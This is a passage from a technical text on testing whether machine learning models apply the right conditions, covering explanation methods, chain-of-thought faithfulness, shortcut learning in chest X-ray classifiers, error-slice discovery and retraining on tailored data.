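- The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model, not just for the adversary. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.
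- The adversary suffered most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it had served as its own filter, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of adversary.
- Stronger adversaries left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. These may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues don't reject the approach, but they advise against using the adversary's own score to judge how hard a set is.

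Most of these objections do not apply to a condition-isolating set, because the tester uses the rule to choose the cases, without looking at any model's answers. Bowman and Dahl themselves accept expert-written sets for diagnosing a specific type of failure. They object only to using such sets as broad benchmarks, since experts tend to write cases about the phenomena they study.

Bowman's complaint about outdated evidence applies to every kind of specific set. On Adversarial SQuAD, the best model tested in 2017 scored 39 out of 100, and a 2019 model scored 69. Yet prominent papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below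 chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have tested with almost the same code, scored 96%.

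## Comparing the gap with explanations of a model's decisions

Explanations of a model's decisions give useful evidence, but they don't show by themselves that the model applies a condition correctly. Testers can calculate how much each input feature contributed to an answer or, with a language model, read the reasoning it writes. Either would be simpler than building a specific test set and interpreting a gap that can have several causes.

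### How LIME and SHAP assign importance

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one answer at a time:

1. Make many copies of the case, each with some features changed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Treat the features with large coefficients as the important ones.

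Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output:

1. Start from the average output, as if nothing were known about the case.
2. Fix one feature at its value in this case, draw the others at random from the data, and record how far the average output moves.
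3. Fix the remaining features one by one in the same way.
4. Repeat this for every order of the features, or for a sample of orders, and average the changes for each feature.

The income-only loan model approves an applicant who earns enough but has missed a payment, so its output for her is 1. It approves 505 of the 1,000 past applicants, so its average output is 0.505. Fixing income at her value raises the average output by 0.495, whether this is done before or after fixing her payment record, and fixing her payment record changes nothing. The SHAP values are therefore 0.495 for income and 0 for payments, which correctly shows that the model ignores the payment record. LIME would also give payments a coefficient of about zero.

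The values depend on how the software draws the other features. Some versions of SHAP draw them only from applicants who share the values already fixed. Only 5 of the 495 applicants with a missed payment earn enough, so fixing her payment record first lowers the average output from 0.505 to 0.01. Averaging over both orders then gives her payment record a value of about −0.25, although the model does not use it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists distorted values for correlated features as a known weakness of SHAP, and the use of altered copies far from the training data as a known weakness of LIME.

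### Importance scores for the welfare networks

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the networks from the welfare experiment. They averaged SHAP values over 500 type A cases for each network. They also examined 120 LIME explanations, none of which contradicted the SHAP results.

SHAP revealed the fault in networks trained on 2,400 type A cases. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most important features, and distance ranked no higher than the noise features. This is consistent with the networks' score of 50% on the distance test.

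With 50,000 training cases, patient type and distance ranked high and the noise features mattered less. The network scored only 64% on the distance test, although someone who saw only these rankings might conclude that it had learned the distance condition.

A network can use a feature incorrectly. Suppose eligibility depends only on the distance condition, half of the patients are in-patients, and half of the spouses live within 50 miles. For an in-patient whose spouse lives 30 miles away, the correct output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. Knowing only the patient type or only the distance leaves the average at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, which gives it a SHAP value of 0.25.

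Suppose a second model has the rule backwards and refuses exactly the claimants it should accept. Each feature then gets −0.25 for the same case. A ranking by average importance ignores the sign of these values, so it is the same for a model that is always right and one that is always wrong.

Low importance is also ambiguous, because sex matters only for claimants aged 60 to 64 and would have little average importance even in a network that applied the age condition perfectly. Steging and colleagues treated its absence as a sign of the fault in the networks trained on 2,400 type A cases, but considered its low rank harmless in networks trained on type B data. The SHAP values alone would not support this distinction, but the scores on the specific test sets do.

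Reading individual explanations would not help much unless the tester chose the cases carefully. A random set of 500 type A cases usually contains nobody who fails only the distance condition.

Image classifiers show a related problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats using three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In another, half of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did. All five importance methods they tried, including a variant of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in test images, whichever version the network was trained on. The methods' output resembled that of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

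Changing the test set did distinguish the networks. Clark and colleagues measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50%. The networks trained with the shortcut fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Those trained with evenly spread watermarks scored 89% on both test sets, so the second set was not harder in itself.

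### Correct answers with incomplete grounds

Language models can give their reasons in words, and a tester can check whether those reasons justify the answer. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RGDT-Bench* for "rule-governed decision tasks", in which a model applies written rules to the facts of a case and justifies its decision. The tasks involve policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions.

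In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One gives a missed deadline as the reason, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. To separate such responses, Zhao and colleagues compared the stated grounds with a reference in five checks:

- **Rule use:** each judgement relies on the rules that govern it.
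- **Conditions:** the response reaches the right judgement on every required condition.
- **Evidence:** the facts of the case support those judgements.
- **Aggregation:** the response combines all the judgements as the rules prescribe, for example by requiring every condition to hold.
- **Outcome:** the final answer is right.

A language model extracted the claims from each response without seeing the reference, and a program then checked them. Three legal experts reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 87% of them. Using the experts' labels instead changed the share of correct answers with incomplete grounds by less than two percentage points for each task.

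Six models wrote 16 responses to each of 904 prompts. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74.4 | 36.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 77.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.7 | 24.8 |
| Average | 69.4 | 40.2 |

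A reason can be incomplete and still valid. Under the lender's rule, low income alone is enough to refuse a loan, but a response that mentioned only income would fail a check that required a judgement on both conditions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard requires more than a sufficient proof. The 40.2% therefore includes valid but brief arguments as well as real mistakes, such as relying on the deadline despite the waiver.

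The original prompts did not explicitly ask for every ground. When Zhao and colleagues added that request, the average share of incomplete grounds fell by only one or two points, so the prompt's wording probably does not explain most of the omissions. This result does not show whether the omitted conditions affect the models' answers. A specific test could show this for the waiver by changing the case so that the policy covers the claim, while keeping the missed deadline and the waiver. A model that ignores waivers would still reject the claim, which would now be the wrong answer.

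Other AI systems were poor at noticing incomplete grounds. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen evaluators, fifteen of them language models with written instructions on what to check. The best evaluator had an AUROC of 57.26% among correct answers, which means it would rate a response with complete grounds above one with incomplete grounds only about 57% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B judged nearly all the responses complete, recognising 98% of the complete ones but only 10% of the incomplete ones.

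The evaluators did not see the reference, so some of their errors may be disagreements about which grounds a task requires. Training on the benchmark's labels helped. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 69% after this training, but only 59% after training on whether the final answers were right.

### The rules that models state for grid puzzles

A model may also state a rule that fits the examples but is not the intended one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC to look for such rules. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for the resulting grid and the rule, then judged whether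 each rule captured the intended idea.

OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when they were in text form, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The share for people was about 7%, but that figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules they gave with correct grids were missing or impossible to classify. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

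One puzzle required the solver to find the bottom shape in a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule that selected the colour with the lowest density, the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule also worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so testing on them could not have revealed the mistake. A specific test set would need stacks in which the bottom shape is not the least dense.

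When the models received the puzzles as images, they often made the opposite mistake, giving the intended rule but the wrong grid. o3 gave the intended rule in 40.0% of its responses, but only 29.2% of its grids were correct. Many of the errors came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid's size wrong. A low score on a specific set could likewise come from poor execution rather than a missing condition.

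The stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of cases, which Beger and colleagues take as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. But several rules can produce the same grid, so a match on one grid is only weak evidence that the model used the stated rule. The rules also varied between attempts. Across three runs of 48 test cases, the rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of the cases.

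Testing a rule on more grids gives a stronger check. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have applied the right rule consistently on some puzzles. On the others, the scores do not show whether it followed a wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

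### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

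*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often than other models, but not consistently. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning with such omissions may be incomplete because of a limited computation budget, rather than unfaithful.

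Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot reach the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence for this, but also a 2026 finding that models often keep generating reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

Reasoning can help a model even when it is invalid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program can check every written step. On problems like those in training, nearly all correct answers came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid chains had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, if two quantities in a problem both equal 21, a step can use the wrong one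 and still produce the right number. If the problem's numbers were changed so that the two quantities differed, the same mistake would produce a wrong number.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on reasoning that belonged to other problems. The model never wrote a valid chain of reasoning, yet it answered 82% of the ordinary problems correctly, mainly because it did well on short ones. They point out that invalid text does not show what the model computed internally. Their results concern whether the text justifies the answer, not whether it faithfully describes that computation.

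The text may also lack information that the model holds internally. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether its solution to a maths problem would be wrong. After the first reasoning step, this classifier had an AUROC of 79%, compared with 59% for one that used the text of the same step. The text classifier used only word frequencies, so a more capable reader might have found signs of error that it missed.

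### What each kind of evidence can establish

An explanation of a model's behaviour is testable if it predicts how the behaviour would change with the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by this standard in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program and misstated the range of its random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The suspected cause was the misleading names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

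Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations help predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the other model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Similar tools helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model in earlier experiments, so the tools may still be useful for other purposes.

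Renaming the inputs is in effect a small specific test. Only tests like this, which change the input and observe the answer, can establish how often a model gets a condition right, but someone has to think of the condition first. Importance scores and written reasoning can suggest shortcuts nobody had listed, such as the density rule, and a tester can then build a set to check them. Importance scores near zero over many cases are also good evidence that a model neglects a feature, if the correct rule would use that feature often.

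Written reasons matter in their own right when people are entitled to know why a decision went against them. A model might handle waivers correctly in every test case and still write a refusal letter that doesn't mention the claimant's waiver. The claimant could not tell from the letter whether the decision considered it, and no score on a specific set would reveal this defect.

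## Finding the subset when nobody knows the shortcut

A tester can build a specific test set only after naming a condition or suspecting a shortcut. An X-ray classifier has no written rule to take conditions from, and its shortcut may be one that only a radiologist would notice. In such cases, testers have to start from the model's errors and work out what those errors have in common.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

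*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that look different. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, the overall score mostly reflects the common ones and can hide poor results on a rare one, a problem the paper calls hidden stratification.

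The main example is collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist looked through the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present, and about 80% had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

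Doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see, so difficulty could explain part of this difference. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* by comparing only the smallest quarter of collapses. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. With a simple classifier on top, MedImageInsights detected 96.7% of the small collapses with a tube but only 50.0% of those without. Training the whole network on the task raised detection without a tube to 72.0%. Only 138 small collapses had no tube, and the 95% interval for the 50.0% figure is 29% to 64%.

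The same study trained the models to outline the collapsed area, a task in which a tube helps much less. After full training, every model did slightly better on the small collapses without a tube. These collapses were therefore probably no harder to see, so the tube is the likely reason for the difference in detection. In this dataset, labeling every X-ray with a tube as a collapsed lung would be right 81% of the time.

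The size of a drain gap also depends on the negative cases. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) divided both the positive and the negative cases by drain. A network that detected only drains would then score an AUROC of 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. A shortcut would instead show up as scores well below the overall score in both groups. The model they tested, MedCLIP, scored 0.840 on X-rays with drains, 0.812 on those without and 0.839 overall, so drains seem to have helped it little. But the drain labels for the negative cases came from another classifier, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected had a drain despite the label "no drain".

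### Testing at an outside hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

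The network could use the hospital as a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Another network could correctly identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

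To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
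| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. On the Indiana images, it did worse with every unequal division than with the equal one, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score there is uncertain by about nine points.

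The researchers could have found this shortcut without the Indiana data. The original pooled network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone, because knowing the hospital does not help when every case comes from the same one.

Testing on data from an outside hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects the drain instead of the collapse itself may do well at every hospital, as Zech and colleagues point out.

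Large drops between sites are still common. Ishikawa (2026), in *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs*, tested a published single-site model whose AUROC fell from 0.96 on data from its own site to 0.71 on recordings from many sources. Some drops have causes other than shortcuts. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), moving models between collections reduced F1 much more than AUROC. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so part of the fall in F1 probably came from a cut-off for positive answers that didn't suit the new data.

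### Scoring by recorded attributes

A tester with only one dataset can begin by grouping cases by recorded attributes, such as age, sex, scanner or department, and scoring the model's answers separately for each group. This can find a large gap in scores if the groups are big enough, but it cannot find one for an attribute that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the attributes available to developers.

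Researchers can sometimes derive an attribute from existing records. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used each patient's earlier clinical context to estimate how likely a finding was before the X-ray. Models tended to do worse on patients for whom the finding was already likely. The models' scores also fell when the researchers matched or reweighted cases so that the context no longer predicted the label.

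Experts can also add labels by hand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture network, which detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of those in one uncommon location and 90.0% of subtle ones. Hand labeling takes a lot of expert time and misses any kind of case the experts do not think to label.

### Clustering the errors

In clustering, a program groups similar images without needing a list of attributes. It compares the images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar images. The tester then looks for groups with many errors.

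Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version on the collapsed lung cases, using the network's final-layer features as the embedding. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error group, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method did not work on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a more elaborate method. It takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases, and it produces groups of cases with a short description of each:

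1. Embed every image with a separate model trained on images and text, which places pictures and phrases in the same space.
2. Group images that are close together and also share a label and a prediction, such as collapsed lungs that the classifier called healthy.
3. Compare each group's average embedding with thousands of phrases and return the closest match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often this works in 1,235 tests, each with a classifier that did badly on a known slice of the data. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35% of the tests on ordinary photographs.

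Domino was less impressive when the classifier's weakness came from a correlation, as with chest drains. In tests of this kind of weakness on photographs, a baseline that only sorted cases by label and prediction did better than Domino's grouping step. If the suspected fault is a shortcut, reading through the false alarms and missed cases, as the radiologist did, may work just as well.

The choice of embedding matters too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering in a network's own representation is inherently limited because training makes the network ignore features that seem irrelevant. This objection applies less to shortcuts, since a network has to represent a feature to rely on it. In the Domino experiments, the classifier's own features did much worse than outside embeddings overall, but the difference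 was much smaller for correlations.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, uses a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then bases its answer on those predictions. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by these concepts and reports which concepts define each cluster. Konforti and colleagues tested it on four datasets with known weak slices. They matched each known slice to the most similar cluster and checked that cluster's ten most typical cases. On average, 83 to 100% of these cases belonged to the known slice, compared with 41 to 86% for Domino and 8 to 15% for simple clustering.

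These figures overstate what a tester could expect when the shortcut is unknown. The list of concepts already included the shortcut. In one dataset, for example, the researchers coloured certain pairs of digits red and added "red" to the list. They also used the known slices to decide which cluster to check, whereas a tester would have to inspect all the clusters. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters contain only unrelated errors, and they propose a score for deciding which to inspect first.

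### Weak concepts inside a language model

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) search a language model's internal activity instead of clustering its errors. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Another program gives each feature a label, such as "palindrome checking algorithms".

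The inputs are the model's score on each benchmark question and the strength of each feature while the model reads the question. If mᵢ is the score on question i and sᵢ is the average strength of a feature across its words, then

concept score = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

Suppose the palindrome feature has a strength of 0.6 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, and is inactive elsewhere. Its score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. Bohacek and colleagues average these scores over several benchmarks and rank the features. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 45,000 labelled features, the lowest-ranked features included politely refusing requests, cooking times, palindromes and addition.

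As validation, Bohacek and colleagues note that several of these weaknesses were already known. This shows that the method can find real weaknesses, but it doesn't give a recovery rate like Domino's, because it doesn't count the known weaknesses that the method missed. A feature can score badly only because it is active on hard questions, which they call the "hard-question confound". The labels can also mislead. One weak feature was labeled as being about adjusting the contrast of images, although the model handles only text. The feature was responding to things like photo-editing scripts and tutorials.

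### Testing on another dataset

Error clustering and concept scores both need the model to make errors in the available data. If a shortcut gives the right answer on every test case, no search of those cases can reveal it. This happened in Haroon's study of fake news and sarcasm. On an English collection in which every real article came from Reuters, a language model and two simple word-frequency models all scored 1.000, so there were no errors to examine. The language model's accuracy on a second English collection was 50.1%.

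The usual 80/20 split hid the length shortcut in the first Urdu corpus, because fake articles were much longer than real ones in both parts. On the second Urdu corpus, where the model called almost everything fake, its accuracy was 50.1%. (Haroon gives the F1 score as 0.005, but this matches the F1 for real articles alone. The average over both labels would be about 0.34.)

Haroon also tested a model trained on the second corpus, where length was no guide, and it scored 0.771 on the first. The corpora therefore have enough in common for some of what a model learns to carry over, which suggests that the failure came from the first corpus's training data and not just from the change of source.

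The evidence that the model relied on length in particular is weaker. When Haroon cut every article in the first corpus to 50 words and retrained the model, its score on that corpus fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model may have had other cues, but the cut also left some of the difference in length, since real articles averaged only 35 words. A more direct test would shorten the articles in the second corpus to 35 words and check whether the original model classified them as real.

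Interpreting a model's score on a new dataset also requires comparing it with the score of a model trained on that dataset. A sarcasm model scored 0.788 on forum posts like those in its training data and 0.642 on tweets, a drop of 14.6 points. But a model trained on the tweets scored only 0.688, so most of the drop is probably because the tweets are harder to classify.

The second dataset must also be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee for foundation models. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening, does not count one model's result as external validation because the model's developers had already used the dataset it was tested on.

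### Confirming a found slice

A search through enough slices will turn up low scores by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. If a tester scores 1,000 random slices of 50 cases each, about 25 will score 80% or less, and about three will score 76% or less.

A correction for multiple comparisons helps if the tester can count the slices, but a clustering program chooses among far more groupings than it reports. Some methods also use the errors to form the groups. CB-SLICE clusters only cases that the model got wrong, so the model's accuracy on those cases is zero by design. The tester therefore needs fresh cases to find out whether the weakness is real:

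1. Before searching, set aside part of the data.
2. Describe the slice in terms of the cases and not the model's answers, for example "collapsed lung without a drain".
3. Ask someone who has not seen the model's answers to find the cases in the reserved data that fit the description.
4. Score the model on those cases and on the rest of the reserved data.

Suppose someone writes a description of one of the groups that scored 76%, and 200 reserved cases fit it. If the low score was due to chance, the model should now score about 90%, give or take 4 points. If its true accuracy on such cases is 76%, it should score within about 6 points of that. Even a real weakness will often look milder on fresh cases, because a search tends to pick groups where the model did worse than usual by chance. Rare groups take much more data to confirm, since finding 200 cases from a group that makes up 1% of the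 data requires about 20,000 cases.

Repeating the search on most of the same data is a weaker check than using new questions. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the questions each time, and the concept scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. For a simple average, this procedure produces about half the variation that a new set of questions would. Each repeat also keeps most of the questions that gave a concept its low score.

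Pedersen and colleagues cite a later study that found the same chest-drain gap in a second collection of X-rays, and another in which six newer models all did better on X-rays with drains.

Fresh cases can confirm that a model does badly on a slice but may not show why. On the bone and joint X-rays, the model's AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the X-rays with this disease were originally labeled abnormal, so faulty labels may explain much of the difference. A tester who still suspects a shortcut after correcting the labels can build a shortcut-breaking set and a matched set to test for it.

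## Retraining on the missing cases and testing again

Once a specific test set has shown which condition a model has missed, developers can train the model on cases decided by that condition. This is the fourth step of the method in Steging and colleagues' 2023 study of the right to a fair trial. The tester uses the scores on the specific test sets to design a training set with more cases where a single condition decides the answer. The developers then retrain the model on it and repeat every test.

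### The fair-trial experiment

The experiment used an expert model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model starts from 32 factors, each the answer to a yes-or-no question about a case. These determine 14 intermediate factors, which determine five issues. The verdict is a violation only if all five issues hold.

Steging and colleagues generated 5,000 training cases, half of them violations. For the other half, they drew the factors at random and required only that at least one issue fail, so most of these cases failed several issues at once, like the ineligible claimants in the type A welfare data. They trained a small neural network on the cases, then tested it on 5,000 new ones and on a specific test set for each issue. The tailored training set was the same size and had the same share of violations, but each case without a violation failed exactly one issue.

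They repeated the whole process 100 times, generating new data each time. The table gives the mean Matthews correlation coefficients, multiplied by 100.

| Test set | After original training data | After tailored training data |
|---|---|---|
| General | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

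Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be true at the same time. Issues 3 and 5 are more complex, and the original networks had only partly learned them. Training on the tailored data removed about three quarters of the shortfall on issue 3 and four fifths of it on issue 5.

The general score also rose, from 99.49 to 99.90 on a balanced set of 5,000 cases. The welfare networks, by contrast, lost some general accuracy when Steging and colleagues retrained them on type B data. The fair-trial cases have no noise features or numerical thresholds, which may explain the difference.

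These networks had only mild faults before retraining. The welfare networks had learned nothing about distance, so their recovery is better evidence that tailored data can teach a network a condition it had missed entirely.

### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Legal datasets are often small and contain errors and gaps, so Steging and colleagues varied the size, errors and gaps of the training data one at a time. They kept the test sets free of errors and gaps, so the scores measure how well a network learned the rule from poor data, not how well it would judge an incomplete case.

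Across training sets of 10 to 40,000 cases, more data improved both the general and the specific scores. The tailored data gave better results than the original data, especially when the training sets were small. With more data, networks trained on either kind came close to a perfect score, so they could differ only slightly.

Steging and colleagues made the data inconsistent by flipping a share of the factor values at random and leaving the verdicts unchanged. Tailored data gave higher general scores when they flipped less than about 30% of the values, and it usually gave higher specific scores up to about 40%. At 50%, each recorded value was random, and the scores fell to around zero. They consider even 30% unusual in practice, since it means about ten wrong factors in every case.

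Inconsistencies in real cases are often less random. Courts change how they interpret the law, so an old case may have a verdict that a court would not reach today. If the change concerns one issue, the old cases all reflect the same outdated interpretation of it. Random flips don't reproduce this pattern, and the paper suggests that future work flip verdicts or groups of related factors.

To simulate missing facts, the researchers replaced a share of the values with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. The tailored data gave better results at every share below 100%, which left nothing to learn from.

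The main limitation is that a program generated all the cases. To apply the method to real judgments, legal experts would have to read each one and record its factors, and they might find few cases that fail exactly one issue. The expert model also supplied the answers for both training and testing, so a legal mistake in that model would not lower any score. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that a complete expert model, where one exists, would do better than the networks.

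### Waterbirds and worst-group training

Developers can still train on cases where a known shortcut fails, even without a written rule. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this, which combines photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

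A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of images with this mix correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report both average accuracy, which weights the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training data, and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of the four.

Ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues tried to raise the second figure by changing what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all the images, they minimised the average loss in whichever group had the highest:

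max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g images in group g. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each image's effect on training by its group's weight.

At first this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only somewhat, to 76.9%, and did not help at all on a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, including the 56 exceptions, so there was almost no loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results after they prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or penalising large connection weights. They also made an extra allowance for small groups, where networks tend to do worse on new images than on training images. The table gives the best results for each approach, in per cent.

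| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Equal sampling from all four groups | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Worst-group training | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Equal sampling performs nearly as well as worst-group training on Waterbirds but is less dependable elsewhere. On MNLI, the researchers grouped examples by label and by whether they contained a negation such as "never". Equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while worst-group training raised it to 77.7%.

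### Retraining only the last layer

A network that calls a waterbird on land a landbird may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by testing ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training images included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

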